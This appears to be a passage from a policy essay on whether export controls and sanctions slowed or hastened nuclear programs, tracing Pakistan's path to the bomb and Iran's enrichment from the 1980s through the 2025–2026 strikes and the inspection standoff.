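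In *Eating Grass* (2012), Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier general, describes the plan that the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission drew up two months later. It covered every stage of fuel production and both routes to a bomb, and Bhutto approved it within two hours. Bhutto insisted that no foreign contract could stop Pakistani scientists from copying what they bought. The commission planned to buy plants under IAEA inspection, learn from them, and build uninspected ones. In 1973 it also began developing fuel for its only power reactor, the Canadian-built one at Karachi, because it did not expect foreign supplies to last. As in India, self-reliance was official policy before the embargo made it necessary.

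Feroz Khan adds that the planners feared their chance to develop weapons would not last, so they started on all the stages at once. This is the best evidence of acceleration in the Pakistani record, though the planners were hurried by the prospect of tighter controls, most of which came later.

The rush may not have saved time. When East Pakistan broke away, the commission lost nearly half its trained staff and was left with fewer than three hundred people. In 1973 its engineers studied an uninspected reactor well suited to making plutonium for bombs, but the commission shelved the project for lack of trained people and did not revive it until the mid-1980s. Bhutto's government made the shortage worse by declaring the Ahmadis, a religious minority, non-Muslim, after which the commission kept Ahmadi scientists away from secret work.

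### What Canada's departure did

After India's test, Canada demanded that its nuclear customers join the NPT and open all their facilities to inspectors. On 23 December 1976 it stopped supplying the Karachi reactor with fuel, heavy water, spare parts and technical help. Pakistani engineers produced their first fuel bundle two years later, and the government announced the completion of a fuel factory in August 1980. Feroz Khan reports that home-made fuel saved $40 million a year and that no pellet failed in ten years of use. N. M. Butt, a former head of Pakistan's main nuclear research institute, told him that the embargo had made the country "more nuclear capable".

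Butt has a point about the fuel, but supplying a power station with fuel is different from building a bomb. The closest connection between the two was a chemical complex in southern Punjab, which made uranium oxide for the Karachi reactor and also uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. The commission began work on the complex in 1975–76, before Canada left. Pakistan would have needed to make its own gas anyway, because trying to buy it abroad would have revealed the secret centrifuge plant.

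### The French contract

Pakistan opened talks on a reprocessing plant at Chashma in 1973 and signed a contract with the French company SGN in October 1974. The two countries completed the deal in 1976, after Pakistan accepted IAEA inspection of the plant. Reprocessing is hard to justify for a country with one power reactor. According to *Eating Grass*, Pakistan's atomic energy commission planned to build eight more reactors partly to give the plant an economic rationale.

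Washington tried to talk both sides out of the deal. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), a collection of declassified documents, includes an April 1977 proposal to offer Bhutto fighter aircraft, economic aid and help paying for a French power reactor if he gave up the plant. President Carter was sceptical of the package, and in July the army overthrew Bhutto and put General Zia ul-Haq in charge.

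A British government file from early 1977, summarised in *Pages 56-59 from FCO 66927* (2023), records that France was willing to cancel the deal but that Pakistan was unlikely to agree before its March election. France then proposed changing the design so that the plant would produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium that could not be used in a weapon. Zia's refusal convinced the French that he wanted a bomb, and they withdrew. Pakistan announced the cancellation on 23 August 1978.

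It is hard to say how much American pressure contributed. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, urged his colleagues to keep quiet about the decision. In a memo quoted in Dawn's *US lobbied to stop Pakistan nuclear drive*, he warned that it would "severely embarrass" President Giscard d'Estaing if he seemed to give in to Washington. That suggests the pressure was real, but Zia's refusal of the modified plant probably mattered at least as much.

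The cancellation stopped the project, although French civil engineers were still at Chashma that November, according to a cable in the US State Department's *Pakistan Reprocessing Plant* (1978). Documents published by the Wilson Center show that Pakistan secretly looked for the technology to finish the plant alone, but it had little success. The National Security Archive quotes a description of the site as an "empty shell", and it remained one for decades.

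### Centrifuges from 1974

American intelligence overlooked Pakistan's enrichment route. In an April 1978 study that did not consider enrichment, the CIA predicted that if the French deal collapsed, the odds of any Pakistani explosive program would "sharply diminish", and that even a very crude device was probably many years away. Its analysts seem to have assumed that a poor country could not build centrifuges, or that they would notice in time if it tried.

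Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands on Urenco's centrifuge program. According to Dawn, he first wrote to Bhutto on 17 September 1974, four months after India's test. In February 1975 Bhutto approved about $450 million for nuclear projects that included a centrifuge plant. Khan took Urenco's designs and built a network of buyers in Western countries. The Dutch suspected him of spying in 1975 and may have missed the best chance to stop him.

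*An end to the first 'easy' phase*, a study of the French deal, finds that British officials first saw hints of these purchases in 1976, the year Pakistan and France completed their agreement. So Pakistan was pursuing both routes while it still expected to get the French plant. India's test and A. Q. Khan's offer explain the timing of the centrifuge project much better than the deal's cancellation in 1978.

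The purchases succeeded because Pakistan was buying dual-use parts, which the trigger list did not cover. David Albright, who has written a history of the network, told a Carnegie Endowment audience that most of the companies involved did not know what they were contributing to. In 1978, British officials were still discussing how to tell Pakistan that controls on inverters were coming, according to a Foreign Office file summarised in *Page 121 from FCO 372113* (2023). By the time Britain acted, Pakistan had bought what it needed, and its engineers soon learned to make inverters themselves.

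In January 1979 American intelligence judged that Pakistan probably had all the designs, plans and expertise critical to running an enrichment plant, and that better export controls could only "marginally complicate" the program. This was slightly too pessimistic, because Pakistan had not obtained Dutch designs for keeping the centrifuges from vibrating too much and crashing. A. Q. Khan's engineers had to solve that problem themselves. Denial of the designs gave them extra work, as the model predicts, although Dutch secrecy, rather than an export list, kept the designs from them.

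By 1983 the plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad, had produced enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. Over the next two years Pakistan carried out cold tests, which check a bomb's components without setting off a nuclear explosion. It exploded its first nuclear devices in late May 1998, about two weeks after India's second round of tests.

### Would the French plant have been quicker?

Nobody can know how Pakistan's program would have gone if the plant at Chashma had been finished. But American analysts repeatedly estimated when Pakistan might have a bomb, and their assumptions changed as the French deal was made and then fell through. The September 1974 forecast is from Dawn and the others are from the National Security Archive.

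| Date of forecast | Assumption | Expected bomb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 1974 | Extensive foreign help | Not before 1980 |
| September 1974 | None stated | About 1984 |
| December 1975 | Access to a reprocessing plant | As early as 1978 |
| January 1979 | Plutonium, after France withdrew | Enough for one device by 1982 |
| January 1979 | Enriched uranium | Test by 1983, more likely 1984 |

The 1975 forecast estimated the earliest technically feasible date, and only for a crude device that no aircraft or missile could carry. If the forecast was right, losing the French plant delayed Pakistan by about five years. But the same document gave 1978 for Taiwan and Argentina, and neither has ever built a bomb. The French plant was also far from finished in 1978. A more realistic guess for a bomb made with the plant's help is the early 1980s, about when the centrifuges produced enough uranium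 for one.

Even that guess assumes Pakistan would have cheated. Both the Karachi reactor and the French plant would have been under safeguards, so Pakistan would have had to take used fuel without the inspectors noticing, or expel them. Pakistani officials told Feroz Khan that they never planned to do either. One of the reactor's senior engineers called it a myth that anyone could have extracted bomb plutonium from its fuel. The CIA disagreed. It thought the French plant was the right size to process the reactor's output if Pakistan ran the reactor to make bomb plutonium. The officials have an obvious motive to deny such a plan, but their account fits Pakistan's strategy of learning from inspected plants and copying them.

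Under that strategy, the French plant would mainly have been a place to learn reprocessing. Pakistan would still have needed its own reprocessing plant and an uninspected reactor to supply it with fuel, and it had shelved the reactor for reasons unrelated to the embargo. Plutonium would then have come years later than enriched uranium. So centrifuges probably were the quicker route for a government that did not want to break its agreements openly, but denial had not led Pakistan to choose them. The cancellation probably had little effect on the date of the first bomb unless Pakistan was willing to cheat, in which case it removed a second chance of getting one by the early 1980s.

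The cancellation might still have helped Pakistan's centrifuge program by freeing money and engineers, but Pakistan's efforts to finish the French plant suggest that it had not given up on plutonium. American officials may have helped the program more by concentrating on the French contract while A. Q. Khan was buying centrifuge parts, though that was an avoidable intelligence failure.

### How much came from China and other friends

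Foreign governments that ignored the embargo also made the program much faster. At the same Carnegie Endowment event, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig said that China gave Pakistan a bomb design, help with enrichment and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons.

Accounts differ on the date of the transfer. *Chinese aid to Pakistan's nuclear weapons program* (2017) reproduces a passage stating that Pakistan received the design and 50 kilograms of uranium in 1981. A. Q. Khan wrote that the transfer took place in 1982 and that China had already tested the design, according to The Daily Beast's *Pakistan's Dirty Nuclear Secret*. The CIA had information that a package of design data might have arrived in the late 1970s, according to Pakistan Today's *China provided nuclear weapons designs to Pakistan*. American officials were slow to accept that China was helping. One told an advisory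 committee in September 1979 that he did not believe it was. Only in 1983 did State Department analysts conclude that China was helping Pakistan to produce bomb material and possibly to design a weapon, in a report quoted in Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009).

Since Kahuta had made enough uranium for a bomb by 1983, the Chinese uranium could have brought the first weapon forward by only a year or two. The Chinese bomb design probably helped more. Pakistan did not test a nuclear weapon until 1998, and a design that had already worked in China would have given it much more confidence in an untested bomb.

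Kroenig attributes China's help with Pakistan's weapons to its worry about Indian power, which did not depend on the embargo. Zia asked for the uranium and the design after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and many of Pakistan's centrifuges crashed. He was afraid of losing the plant to an air strike or a natural disaster. A little evidence from the Karachi reactor supports the view that Pakistan turned to China because the West had shut it out. Chinese technicians helped there after the Canadians had gone, and they were glad to study a Canadian reactor because Western controls also restricted exports to China.

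Pakistan also got money and raw material from abroad. Bhutto said in December 1974 that Iran and Arab countries had lent Pakistan about $450 million. Estimates of Libya's contribution run from $100 million to $500 million. Pakistan's own uranium ore was poor, and Libya passed on up to 450 tons of uranium concentrate from Niger outside IAEA supervision. Pakistani engineers did difficult work to make all this function, but they had a stolen European centrifuge, Western components, African uranium and a Chinese bomb design. Denial failed to cut Pakistan off from any of these, so the program's speed is weak evidence of how fast a truly isolated country can go.

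### Aid cut, restored and cut again

The United States imposed and lifted sanctions on Pakistan depending on what it needed from the country. The laws that put India's aid at risk also applied to Pakistan. The Symington Amendment of 1976 covered enrichment, and the Glenn Amendment of 1977 covered reprocessing.

In September 1977 the Carter administration quietly stopped development aid because of the French plant. On 2 October 1978 it told Pakistan that aid could resume, since France had withdrawn. Four days later Joseph Nye, a State Department official, told Senator Glenn of signs that Pakistan was trying to acquire centrifuges, which offered another route to the bomb.

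In January 1979 the American ambassador, Arthur Hummel, showed Zia satellite photographs of Kahuta. Zia called the accusation "absolutely ridiculous" and offered to let American experts visit any site they liked, but his officials then withdrew the offer. On 6 April the United States announced that it had suspended aid under the Symington Amendment. That month Hummel proposed that Pakistan keep enrichment to a research scale and accept inspection of any reprocessing in return for renewed aid. By June, President Carter's national security adviser was calling the situation an impasse. European allies were reluctant to join in, and American officials had rated the prospects as "poor" before the suspension began. Hummel thought that export controls would only delay the program, and that nothing short of a security guarantee against India would change Pakistan's mind.

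The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 made Pakistan indispensable to the United States. Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". In April 1980 the CIA reported that officials in Islamabad thought Washington was "reconciled to a Pakistani nuclear weapons capability". After Reagan became president in 1981, Congress waived the sanctions and approved a much larger aid package. Pakistan accumulated enough uranium for its first bomb and ran its cold tests while receiving American aid.

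In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which allowed aid to Pakistan to continue only if the president certified each year that the country did not have a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush gave that certification until October 1990, when Bush declined and aid stopped. The Soviet army had left Afghanistan the year before. Pakistan had already had enough uranium for a weapon for about seven years, so the cutoff could not delay its first bomb, and it did not persuade Pakistan to give up its capability.

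The waivers certainly made it easier, politically and financially, for Pakistan to build the bomb, and the dates fit the conclusion of critics of American policy that the waivers explain its success. But the waivers lifted a punishment, while the United States kept trying to deny Pakistan nuclear technology throughout. By January 1979 Pakistan already had most of what it needed. The suspended aid was also modest. The package on offer in October 1978 was worth between $77 million and $117 million, well below the loans Bhutto had raised from Iran and the Arab states. Sanctions kept up through the 1980s might have slowed the program or forced a bargain, though a government that believed its survival was at stake would probably have carried on.

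The waivers did the most damage to the credibility of American threats and promises. In Saunders, Coe and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-9* (2019), a discussion of Nicholas Miller's book on American nonproliferation policy, Andrew Coe argues that offers of aid did not persuade Pakistan to stop its nuclear program because it expected to get the aid either way. In the 1980s, Pakistan did receive aid without stopping the program.

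American aid may have helped dissuade Pakistan from testing. The Carter administration wanted a waiver that would last as long as Pakistan did not explode a device, and Pakistan did not test, though it had chosen a test site in 1974. This resembles the bargain that Sarkar infers between Washington and India over the Tarapur fuel. But after the aid stopped in 1990, Pakistan still waited more than seven years, until India tested again, so aid cannot fully explain its restraint.

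### Defiance, and a network with things to sell

Feroz Khan makes the strongest case that outside opposition strengthened Pakistan's resolve. He writes that the more India and the West opposed the program, "the more precious it became", and that each small technical success fed a "culture of defiance" among the scientists.

Much of the anger was about unequal treatment. Canada cut off both countries, although only India had tested a nuclear device and Pakistan had accepted inspections of what it bought. In October 1974, while he was pressing Pakistan to hold back, Kissinger visited India and confirmed that America would keep fuelling the Tarapur reactors. Many Pakistanis concluded that the world was punishing them for what India had done. An embargo that applied the same terms to both countries might have caused less resentment, though it would not have made Pakistan less afraid of India.

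This defiance probably did not make the program faster. Feroz Khan himself says that the defeat of 1971 and India's test turned the bomb from one politician's cause into a national consensus, and both came before the embargo. In 1972 Bhutto had ordered his finance minister to give the atomic energy commission money whenever it asked, which left little room to increase the effort. Defiance may have mattered more later, by making it politically impossible for Bhutto's successors to trade the program away. When American diplomats asked for an assurance about reprocessing in August 1978, the foreign minister, Agha Shahi, answered that Pakistan had an "unfettered right to do what it wishes".

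The way Pakistan got around the controls did lasting harm elsewhere. A. Q. Khan's network, which had suppliers, middlemen and a tested product, began selling in the late 1980s. According to Albright, it offered South Africa centrifuge designs in 1989, but South Africa found the price too high. In the 1990s, he writes, it sold Libya a plant with 6,000 centrifuges, along with a weapon design. The network also supplied Iran and North Korea. It operated until 2003, and few of its members faced serious punishment.

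Denial is partly to blame for this, because a country that cannot buy openly has to pay people who are good at buying secretly, and those people can find other customers. But Urenco's governments were already keeping centrifuge technology secret before the embargo, so Pakistan would have needed smugglers anyway if it wanted an uninspected plant. The sales also hurt Pakistan. Rajiv (2014), reviewing Feroz Khan's book, reports his view that the sales did the country "irreparable loss" and were one reason it never got a nuclear deal like India's.

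## Did pressure make Iran enrich faster?

Iran bought its first centrifuge drawings from A. Q. Khan's network in 1987 and needed almost twenty years to get a full chain of them working. By June 2025 it had roughly 20,000 centrifuges and a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. No other country has reached that level without going on to build nuclear weapons. Foreign governments had been trying to hold the program back for most of that time, so Iran looks like strong evidence that pressure backfires.

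Whether it did depends on the kind of pressure. Refusing to sell Iran equipment slowed its engineers down. Iran's biggest jumps in enrichment came in 2010, 2021 and late 2024, when its leaders decided to use existing machines in a new way. Those decisions followed a quarrel over reactor fuel, the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal, sabotage, and censure by the IAEA's board.

The table gives the state of the program at the end of each period. The breakout times from 2013 onwards are American government estimates.

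| Date | Centrifuges installed | Highest enrichment | Enriched uranium (kg) | Breakout time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2003 | About 160 | Small tests only | Almost none | Years |
| November 2013 | About 19,000, half of them running | 20 percent | About 5,000 as gas | 2–3 months |
| January 2016 | About 6,100 | 3.67 percent | At most 203 | About a year |
| June 2025 | About 20,000 | 60 percent | 9,875 | A week or less |
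| November 2026 | Unknown | No known enrichment | Unknown | Unknown |

### Before 2003: refusals and the black market

Iran had no trouble finding suppliers before its 1979 revolution. The Shah's government ordered two power reactors at Bushehr from a West German company. It also lent France a billion dollars and gained the right to a tenth of the output of Eurodif, a large French enrichment plant. The revolutionary government dropped most of this program itself. When it changed its mind in the 1980s, during the war with Iraq, the Germans would not come back to finish Bushehr, and Iran never received any uranium from Eurodif. Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that a country cannot rely on foreign fuel.

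In the 1990s American diplomats persuaded one seller after another to cancel nuclear deals with Iran. Argentina cancelled a sale of fuel-making equipment in 1992, and Russia gave up plans for a centrifuge plant in 1995. In 1997 China abandoned a contract for a conversion plant, which turns uranium concentrate into the gas that centrifuges spin. But China had already handed over the drawings, and Iranian engineers built the plant at Isfahan themselves. They made their first gas there in 2004.

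Iran had started its centrifuge work in 1985. The Khan network sold it drawings, sample parts and later components for about 500 machines, but many of the parts were of poor quality. Iran first enriched uranium to reactor grade in a full chain of 164 centrifuges in April 2006, 21 years after it started. Pakistan, using related European technology, took about nine years to get from A. Q. Khan's first letter to a bomb's worth of uranium. Denial cannot explain the whole difference, because Iran was at war until 1988, gave the work little priority at first, and suspended enrichment for more than two years from late 2003 while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. Still, smugglers with bad parts were a much worse source than the Russian plant would have been.

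Iran was also working on the weapon itself. According to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the IAEA and Western governments believe that Iran had an organised weapons program until 2003. *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, reports that Iran ordered a halt to its covert weapons work that year. An exile group had revealed the secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and American troops had invaded neighbouring Iraq in March 2003. American intelligence later judged that Iran had stopped mainly because of international pressure. Exposure and the fear of attack seem to have brought about the halt, after years of refused sales had failed to do so.

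### 2006 to 2013: many centrifuges, mostly old ones

After the UN Security Council banned nuclear exports to Iran in December 2006, Iran installed centrifuges much faster than before. It had about 3,000 at Natanz in November 2007, almost 9,000 two years later, and about 19,000 at two sites by November 2013. Judged by this count alone, the sanctions failed and may have spurred Iran on.

But in 2003, before there were any UN sanctions to react to, Iran already planned to put about 50,000 centrifuges in Natanz alone. Ten years later it had installed only about a third of them.

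The machines were also poor. Nearly all of them were IR-1s, copies of a 1970s European design that often breaks down. The Khan network had sold Iran drawings of a better machine, whose rotor (the tube that spins) is made of maraging steel, a very strong alloy. Iran told inspectors in 2004 that its workshops could not make the steel rotors, so its engineers had redesigned the machine to use carbon fibre. They then needed a steady supply of carbon fibre, and special steel for other parts. Exporting countries were watching for orders of both.

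The resulting model, the IR-2m, enriches about four or five times as fast as an IR-1. Iran began testing machines of this family in 2008, but by November 2013 it had installed only about 1,000 IR-2ms at Natanz and had not started enriching with them. With 19,000 IR-2ms, its capacity would have been four or five times as large. Materials may not have been the only obstacle, since a new design also takes time to get right. But Iranian agents spent these years trying to buy carbon fibre and maraging steel around the world, so Iranian factories were probably not making enough.

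So the high centrifuge count is partly a sign that denial was working. Iran's effort rose, but it had to build several weak centrifuges to match the output of one good one. Iran also lost about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009 to Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel. That was sabotage rather than denial, and Iran replaced the machines within months.

### The research reactor: shortage or pretext?

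In 1967 the United States supplied Iran with the Tehran Research Reactor, a small reactor that Iran uses to make radioactive isotopes for hospitals. It first ran on American weapons-grade uranium. After the revolution the United States refused to send any more, including fuel that Iran had already paid for. Argentina then adapted the reactor to use uranium enriched to just under 20 percent, and in 1993 delivered about 116 kilograms of that uranium, enough for roughly seventeen years.

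In June 2009 Iran told the IAEA that this fuel was running out and asked for help buying more. American officials saw a chance to get some of Iran's uranium out of the country. Under a plan negotiated that October, Iran would send abroad 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, most of its stock. Russia would enrich it further, and France would make it into fuel for the reactor. For about a year, Iran would have had too little uranium left to make a bomb.

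Iran's negotiators accepted the idea in principle, but politicians in Tehran, including conservatives and President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's reformist rivals, attacked it. Iran then proposed handing over its uranium in batches, on Iranian soil, as the fuel arrived. The other side refused because its main aim was to remove the uranium quickly. On 7 February 2010 Ahmadinejad ordered Iranian scientists to enrich uranium to 20 percent themselves, and they began two days later.

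Brazil and Turkey tried to revive the swap that May. They persuaded Iran to agree to deposit 1,200 kilograms in Turkey, but by then that was only about half of its stock, and Iran said it would keep enriching to 20 percent. The United States rejected the arrangement, and the Security Council imposed new sanctions in June. In February 2012 Iranian engineers loaded the first Iranian-made fuel into the reactor.

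This is the closest the Iranian record comes to a case of denial producing a capability. Iran had a real shortage of reactor fuel, asked to buy it before starting to make it, and ended up with 20 percent uranium and the skill to turn it into fuel, neither of which it had before. The 20 percent uranium also brought Iran much closer to weapons-grade uranium.

The fuel shortage probably doesn't explain everything, though. Foreign governments offered fuel, but Iran rejected their terms, which required it to hand over its uranium first and wait a year for the fuel. After Eurodif, Iran had some reason to refuse. Iran's scientists also needed only two days to start the higher enrichment, and they used the same IR-1 centrifuges as before. So Iran already had the technical ability, and the refusal to sell it fuel changed only what the government chose to do with that ability.

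The quantities fit the pretext theory better. Iran announced in 2011 that it would triple its output of 20 percent uranium and move the work to Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. By January 2014 it had made about 300 kilograms, enough to supply the reactor for about forty years at the rate it had used Argentina's fuel. In 2020 the Iranian parliament ordered production of at least 120 kilograms a year, about as much as Argentina's entire delivery.

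The fuel shortage was probably a real reason for Iran to start enriching to 20 percent and an excuse for how much it went on to enrich. Selling Iran the fuel in 2009, without requiring a swap, would have removed the excuse at little risk, since a few dozen kilograms of uranium in finished fuel plates would be difficult to use in a bomb. In September 2011 Ahmadinejad publicly offered to stop enriching to 20 percent in return for fuel. Western governments did not accept the offer, so nobody found out whether he meant it.

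### The 2015 deal

American and European sanctions on oil and banking cut Iran's oil exports roughly in half in 2012. In 2013, Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get the sanctions lifted, and Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20 percent under an interim agreement in January 2014. Iran and six major powers reached the full deal in July 2015, and it took effect in January 2016.

Iran removed about two thirds of its centrifuges and shipped some 11 tons of low-enriched uranium to Russia. It also agreed for fifteen years to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to keep its stock to no more than 203 kilograms. In return, it got relief from most economic sanctions. It could also import nuclear goods openly through a channel that the Security Council supervised, and buy fuel for the research reactor. The IAEA gained extra powers, including oversight of the number of centrifuges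 and centrifuge parts (Murphy 2026, *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*).

Sanctions helped bring Iran to negotiate, but the United States also had to give up its demand that Iran stop enriching altogether, which years of sanctions had not achieved. After the agreement, with trade partly restored, Iran enriched much less than it had under embargo. This suggests that the Iranian government saw its enrichment program as something it could bargain with. It doesn't prove that open trade makes a country lose interest in enrichment, because the restored trade was in effect a reward for holding back.

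### After 2018: how Iran got to 60 percent

President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions on Iranian oil and banks. These sanctions were penalties, not technology denial, and they broke American commitments under the deal. Iran kept to the limits for another year while it waited for European governments to make up some of the lost trade. From mid-2019 it exceeded the limits one at a time, announcing a new step about every sixty days and calling each one reversible.

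The sequence of events lets us roughly separate the effect of the sanctions from that of sabotage. By November 2020, two and a half years after the American withdrawal, Iran had about twelve times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed, but it was still enriching to only about 4.5 percent. Iran had responded to severe sanctions by enlarging its stockpile while barely raising the enrichment level.

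Sabotage and assassination came just before Iran's jumps in enrichment level. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked the centrifuge assembly centre at Natanz. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* calls it an Israeli sabotage operation. On 27 November gunmen killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist who had led Iran's weapons work. Within days parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 percent, which Iran began in January 2021. In April an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and two days later Iran announced that it would enrich to 60 percent.

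The sabotage very likely determined when Iran announced the move to 60 percent, but the idea was already under discussion. Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, had said in February 2021 that Iran might go that high if it needed to. Iran also had a strong reason to seek more leverage just then, because talks on restoring the deal had opened in Vienna five days before the explosion, with a new American president who wanted an agreement.

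Iran may have lost more from the sabotage of its machines than it gained in enrichment. The sabotage also had a lasting effect on monitoring. After a drone attack on the centrifuge factory at Karaj in June 2021, Iran moved the manufacturing to Isfahan. Inspectors had already lost access to the workshops that February, under the same law that ordered enrichment to 20 percent.

Much of what Iran did over the next four years looks like bargaining. It produced uranium enriched to 60 percent slowly at first and had only about 43 kilograms by May 2022. In mid-2023, during quiet talks with Washington that led to a prisoner exchange, it cut its output from about 9 kilograms a month to about 3, then raised it back to 9 at the end of the year. Iran would not have slowed down if it had been racing for a bomb, and it sped up again too easily for a shortage of equipment to explain the slowdown.

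The last jump is the largest and the best documented. In November 2024 Iran offered to stop adding to its 60 percent stock, then about 182 kilograms, if the IAEA's board did not censure it. The board passed a critical resolution anyway. On 5 December Iran began feeding two linked chains of advanced centrifuges at Fordow with 20 percent enriched uranium from other machines in the plant, instead of 5 percent. Albright and Burkhard, in *IAEA's December 6th Update on Iran*, calculate that making a kilogram of 60 percent uranium in those chains then took less than a quarter as much enrichment work as before. They estimate that Fordow, which had recently averaged at most 5.7 kilograms a month, could then make 25 to 35. Iran made the change before the IAEA could work out the extra inspections it needed.

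Once Iran decided to do this, it only had to rearrange pipes and needed no new technology. It may have been responding to the censure, but it may also have wanted a larger stock of near-weapons-grade uranium to deter an attack, because that autumn Israel had destroyed much of its air defence and badly weakened Hezbollah, its main ally. According to PISM, American intelligence believed that Iran had not restarted its weapons program and was content with "nuclear threshold status", meaning the ability to build a bomb soon if it chose to.

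By 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of it, and Iran had made more than half in the previous eight months. The stockpile contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure. To enrich natural uranium to 90 percent, a plant must remove 992 uranium-238 atoms from every 1,000 atoms of uranium. In reaching 60 percent, Iran had already removed all but about four of those 992.

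Technology denial seems to have mattered less by this stage. More than half of Iran's centrifuges in 2025 were newer models, so it had evidently found or made enough carbon fibre for them. Iran had had the drawings for a better centrifuge since the mid-1990s, but export controls, the difficulty of the design and the limits in the 2015 deal together kept such machines out of large-scale use for about 25 years.

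### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Iran replied the same day that it was opening a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Israel attacked the next morning, before inspectors could visit the plant, and American bombers joined the attack on 22 June.

The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be running. Albright and his colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, studied satellite images from the following November and found almost no rebuilding at Natanz or Fordow. American bombs had probably hit the underground centrifuge hall at Natanz directly, and the plant's electricity supply was still in ruins. The conversion plant at Isfahan, the one China had declined to build, was also wrecked, and without it Iran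 cannot make much new gas for centrifuges.

Export controls have become more useful to Iran's opponents since the bombing. Albright and colleagues point out that the conversion plant depended on imported equipment that is now under sanctions, and that Iran would have to import many other restricted goods to rebuild. The UN sanctions lifted by the 2015 deal came back into force in September 2025. A shortage of foreign parts is a serious problem for a country that has to start again, though it may matter little to one with thousands of working centrifuges.

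Estimates of how much time the strikes had gained varied. PISM reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could restore its capabilities in three to four months, while the CIA thought a first warhead would take at least 12 to 24 months. It also gives a range of 8 to 12 months from some independent experts. The two agencies were estimating somewhat different things, because a state can get some centrifuges running long before it has a warhead. The Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate proved too pessimistic about what Iran would do. Murphy reported in October 2026, almost sixteen months after the attack, that not even Israel was alleging that Iran was enriching.

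Some of that delay may be voluntary. PISM got the impression from satellite images that Iran was in no hurry to dig out its uranium, perhaps because doing so would invite more bombs. But Albright and his colleagues saw clean-up work at three bombed sites that they link to weapons development, though Iran could have been removing evidence rather than preparing to rebuild. They also saw that construction was nearly finished in tunnels under a mountain near Natanz, where Iran had said it would assemble centrifuges.

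The bombing seems to have hardened opinion in Tehran. In the autumn of 2025 some public figures called for Iran to quickly build a nuclear arsenal, though PISM considers this a minority view. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, quotes the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, as saying that Iran's right to enrichment is "undeniable" and that America could not get through negotiations what it had failed to get through war. This resolve has not yet led to any known enrichment, and it was a reaction to bombing, not to refused exports.

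### The 2026 war and the missing uranium

Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA on 2 July 2025. In September the two sides signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume, but Iran cancelled it on 20 November, after the IAEA's board demanded full cooperation. In early February 2026 Iran told the agency that continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Ali Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba succeeded him.

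The second campaign did less damage to the nuclear program than the first. According to the IAEA, it damaged the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz and severely damaged a heavy water plant. PISM noted in late March that the attackers had so far avoided further damage to Fordow and Isfahan. Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026) describes a June assessment much the same as the one before the war, although the war's stated aim was to keep Iran from building a bomb.

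Diplomacy has not brought the inspectors back. In June, IAEA head Rafael Grossi signalled that they would visit the enrichment sites. ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026) called the visits a key component of an interim deal between Washington and Tehran. But Iran's foreign ministry had said the day before that it had no plan to let inspectors into the damaged sites, according to Xinhua's *IAEA chief says inspectors to visit Iran nuclear facilities* (2026). In August, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said there must first be an approved procedure for inspecting sites in wartime, as Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) reported.

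By November large-scale fighting had mostly stopped without a peace agreement. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) quotes Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's national security council, refusing to give up "a single atom" of enriched material. Iran told the IAEA that month that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany answered that there was no technical obstacle to a visit and accused Iran of "stonewalling".

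Iran's argument is partly convincing. Iran let inspectors into the Bushehr power station in June and September, even though it had reported attacks there in the spring, so danger to the inspectors cannot be the whole reason for keeping them out elsewhere. But Bushehr runs on Russian fuel and holds no secrets, while a precise report on the location of the 60 percent uranium would be very useful to anyone planning to bomb or seize it. The Associated Press reports that Iran has complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program.

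The IAEA has become more worried about the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the first attack. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) covers the agency's confidential report of 13 November on the plant. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is, whether it works, or whether it contains any uranium. Diplomats believe it is in a network of tunnels that the bombing left largely intact. Grossi said in March that a little over 200 kilograms of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent was probably in the same tunnels, enough for almost five bombs by the IAEA's measure.

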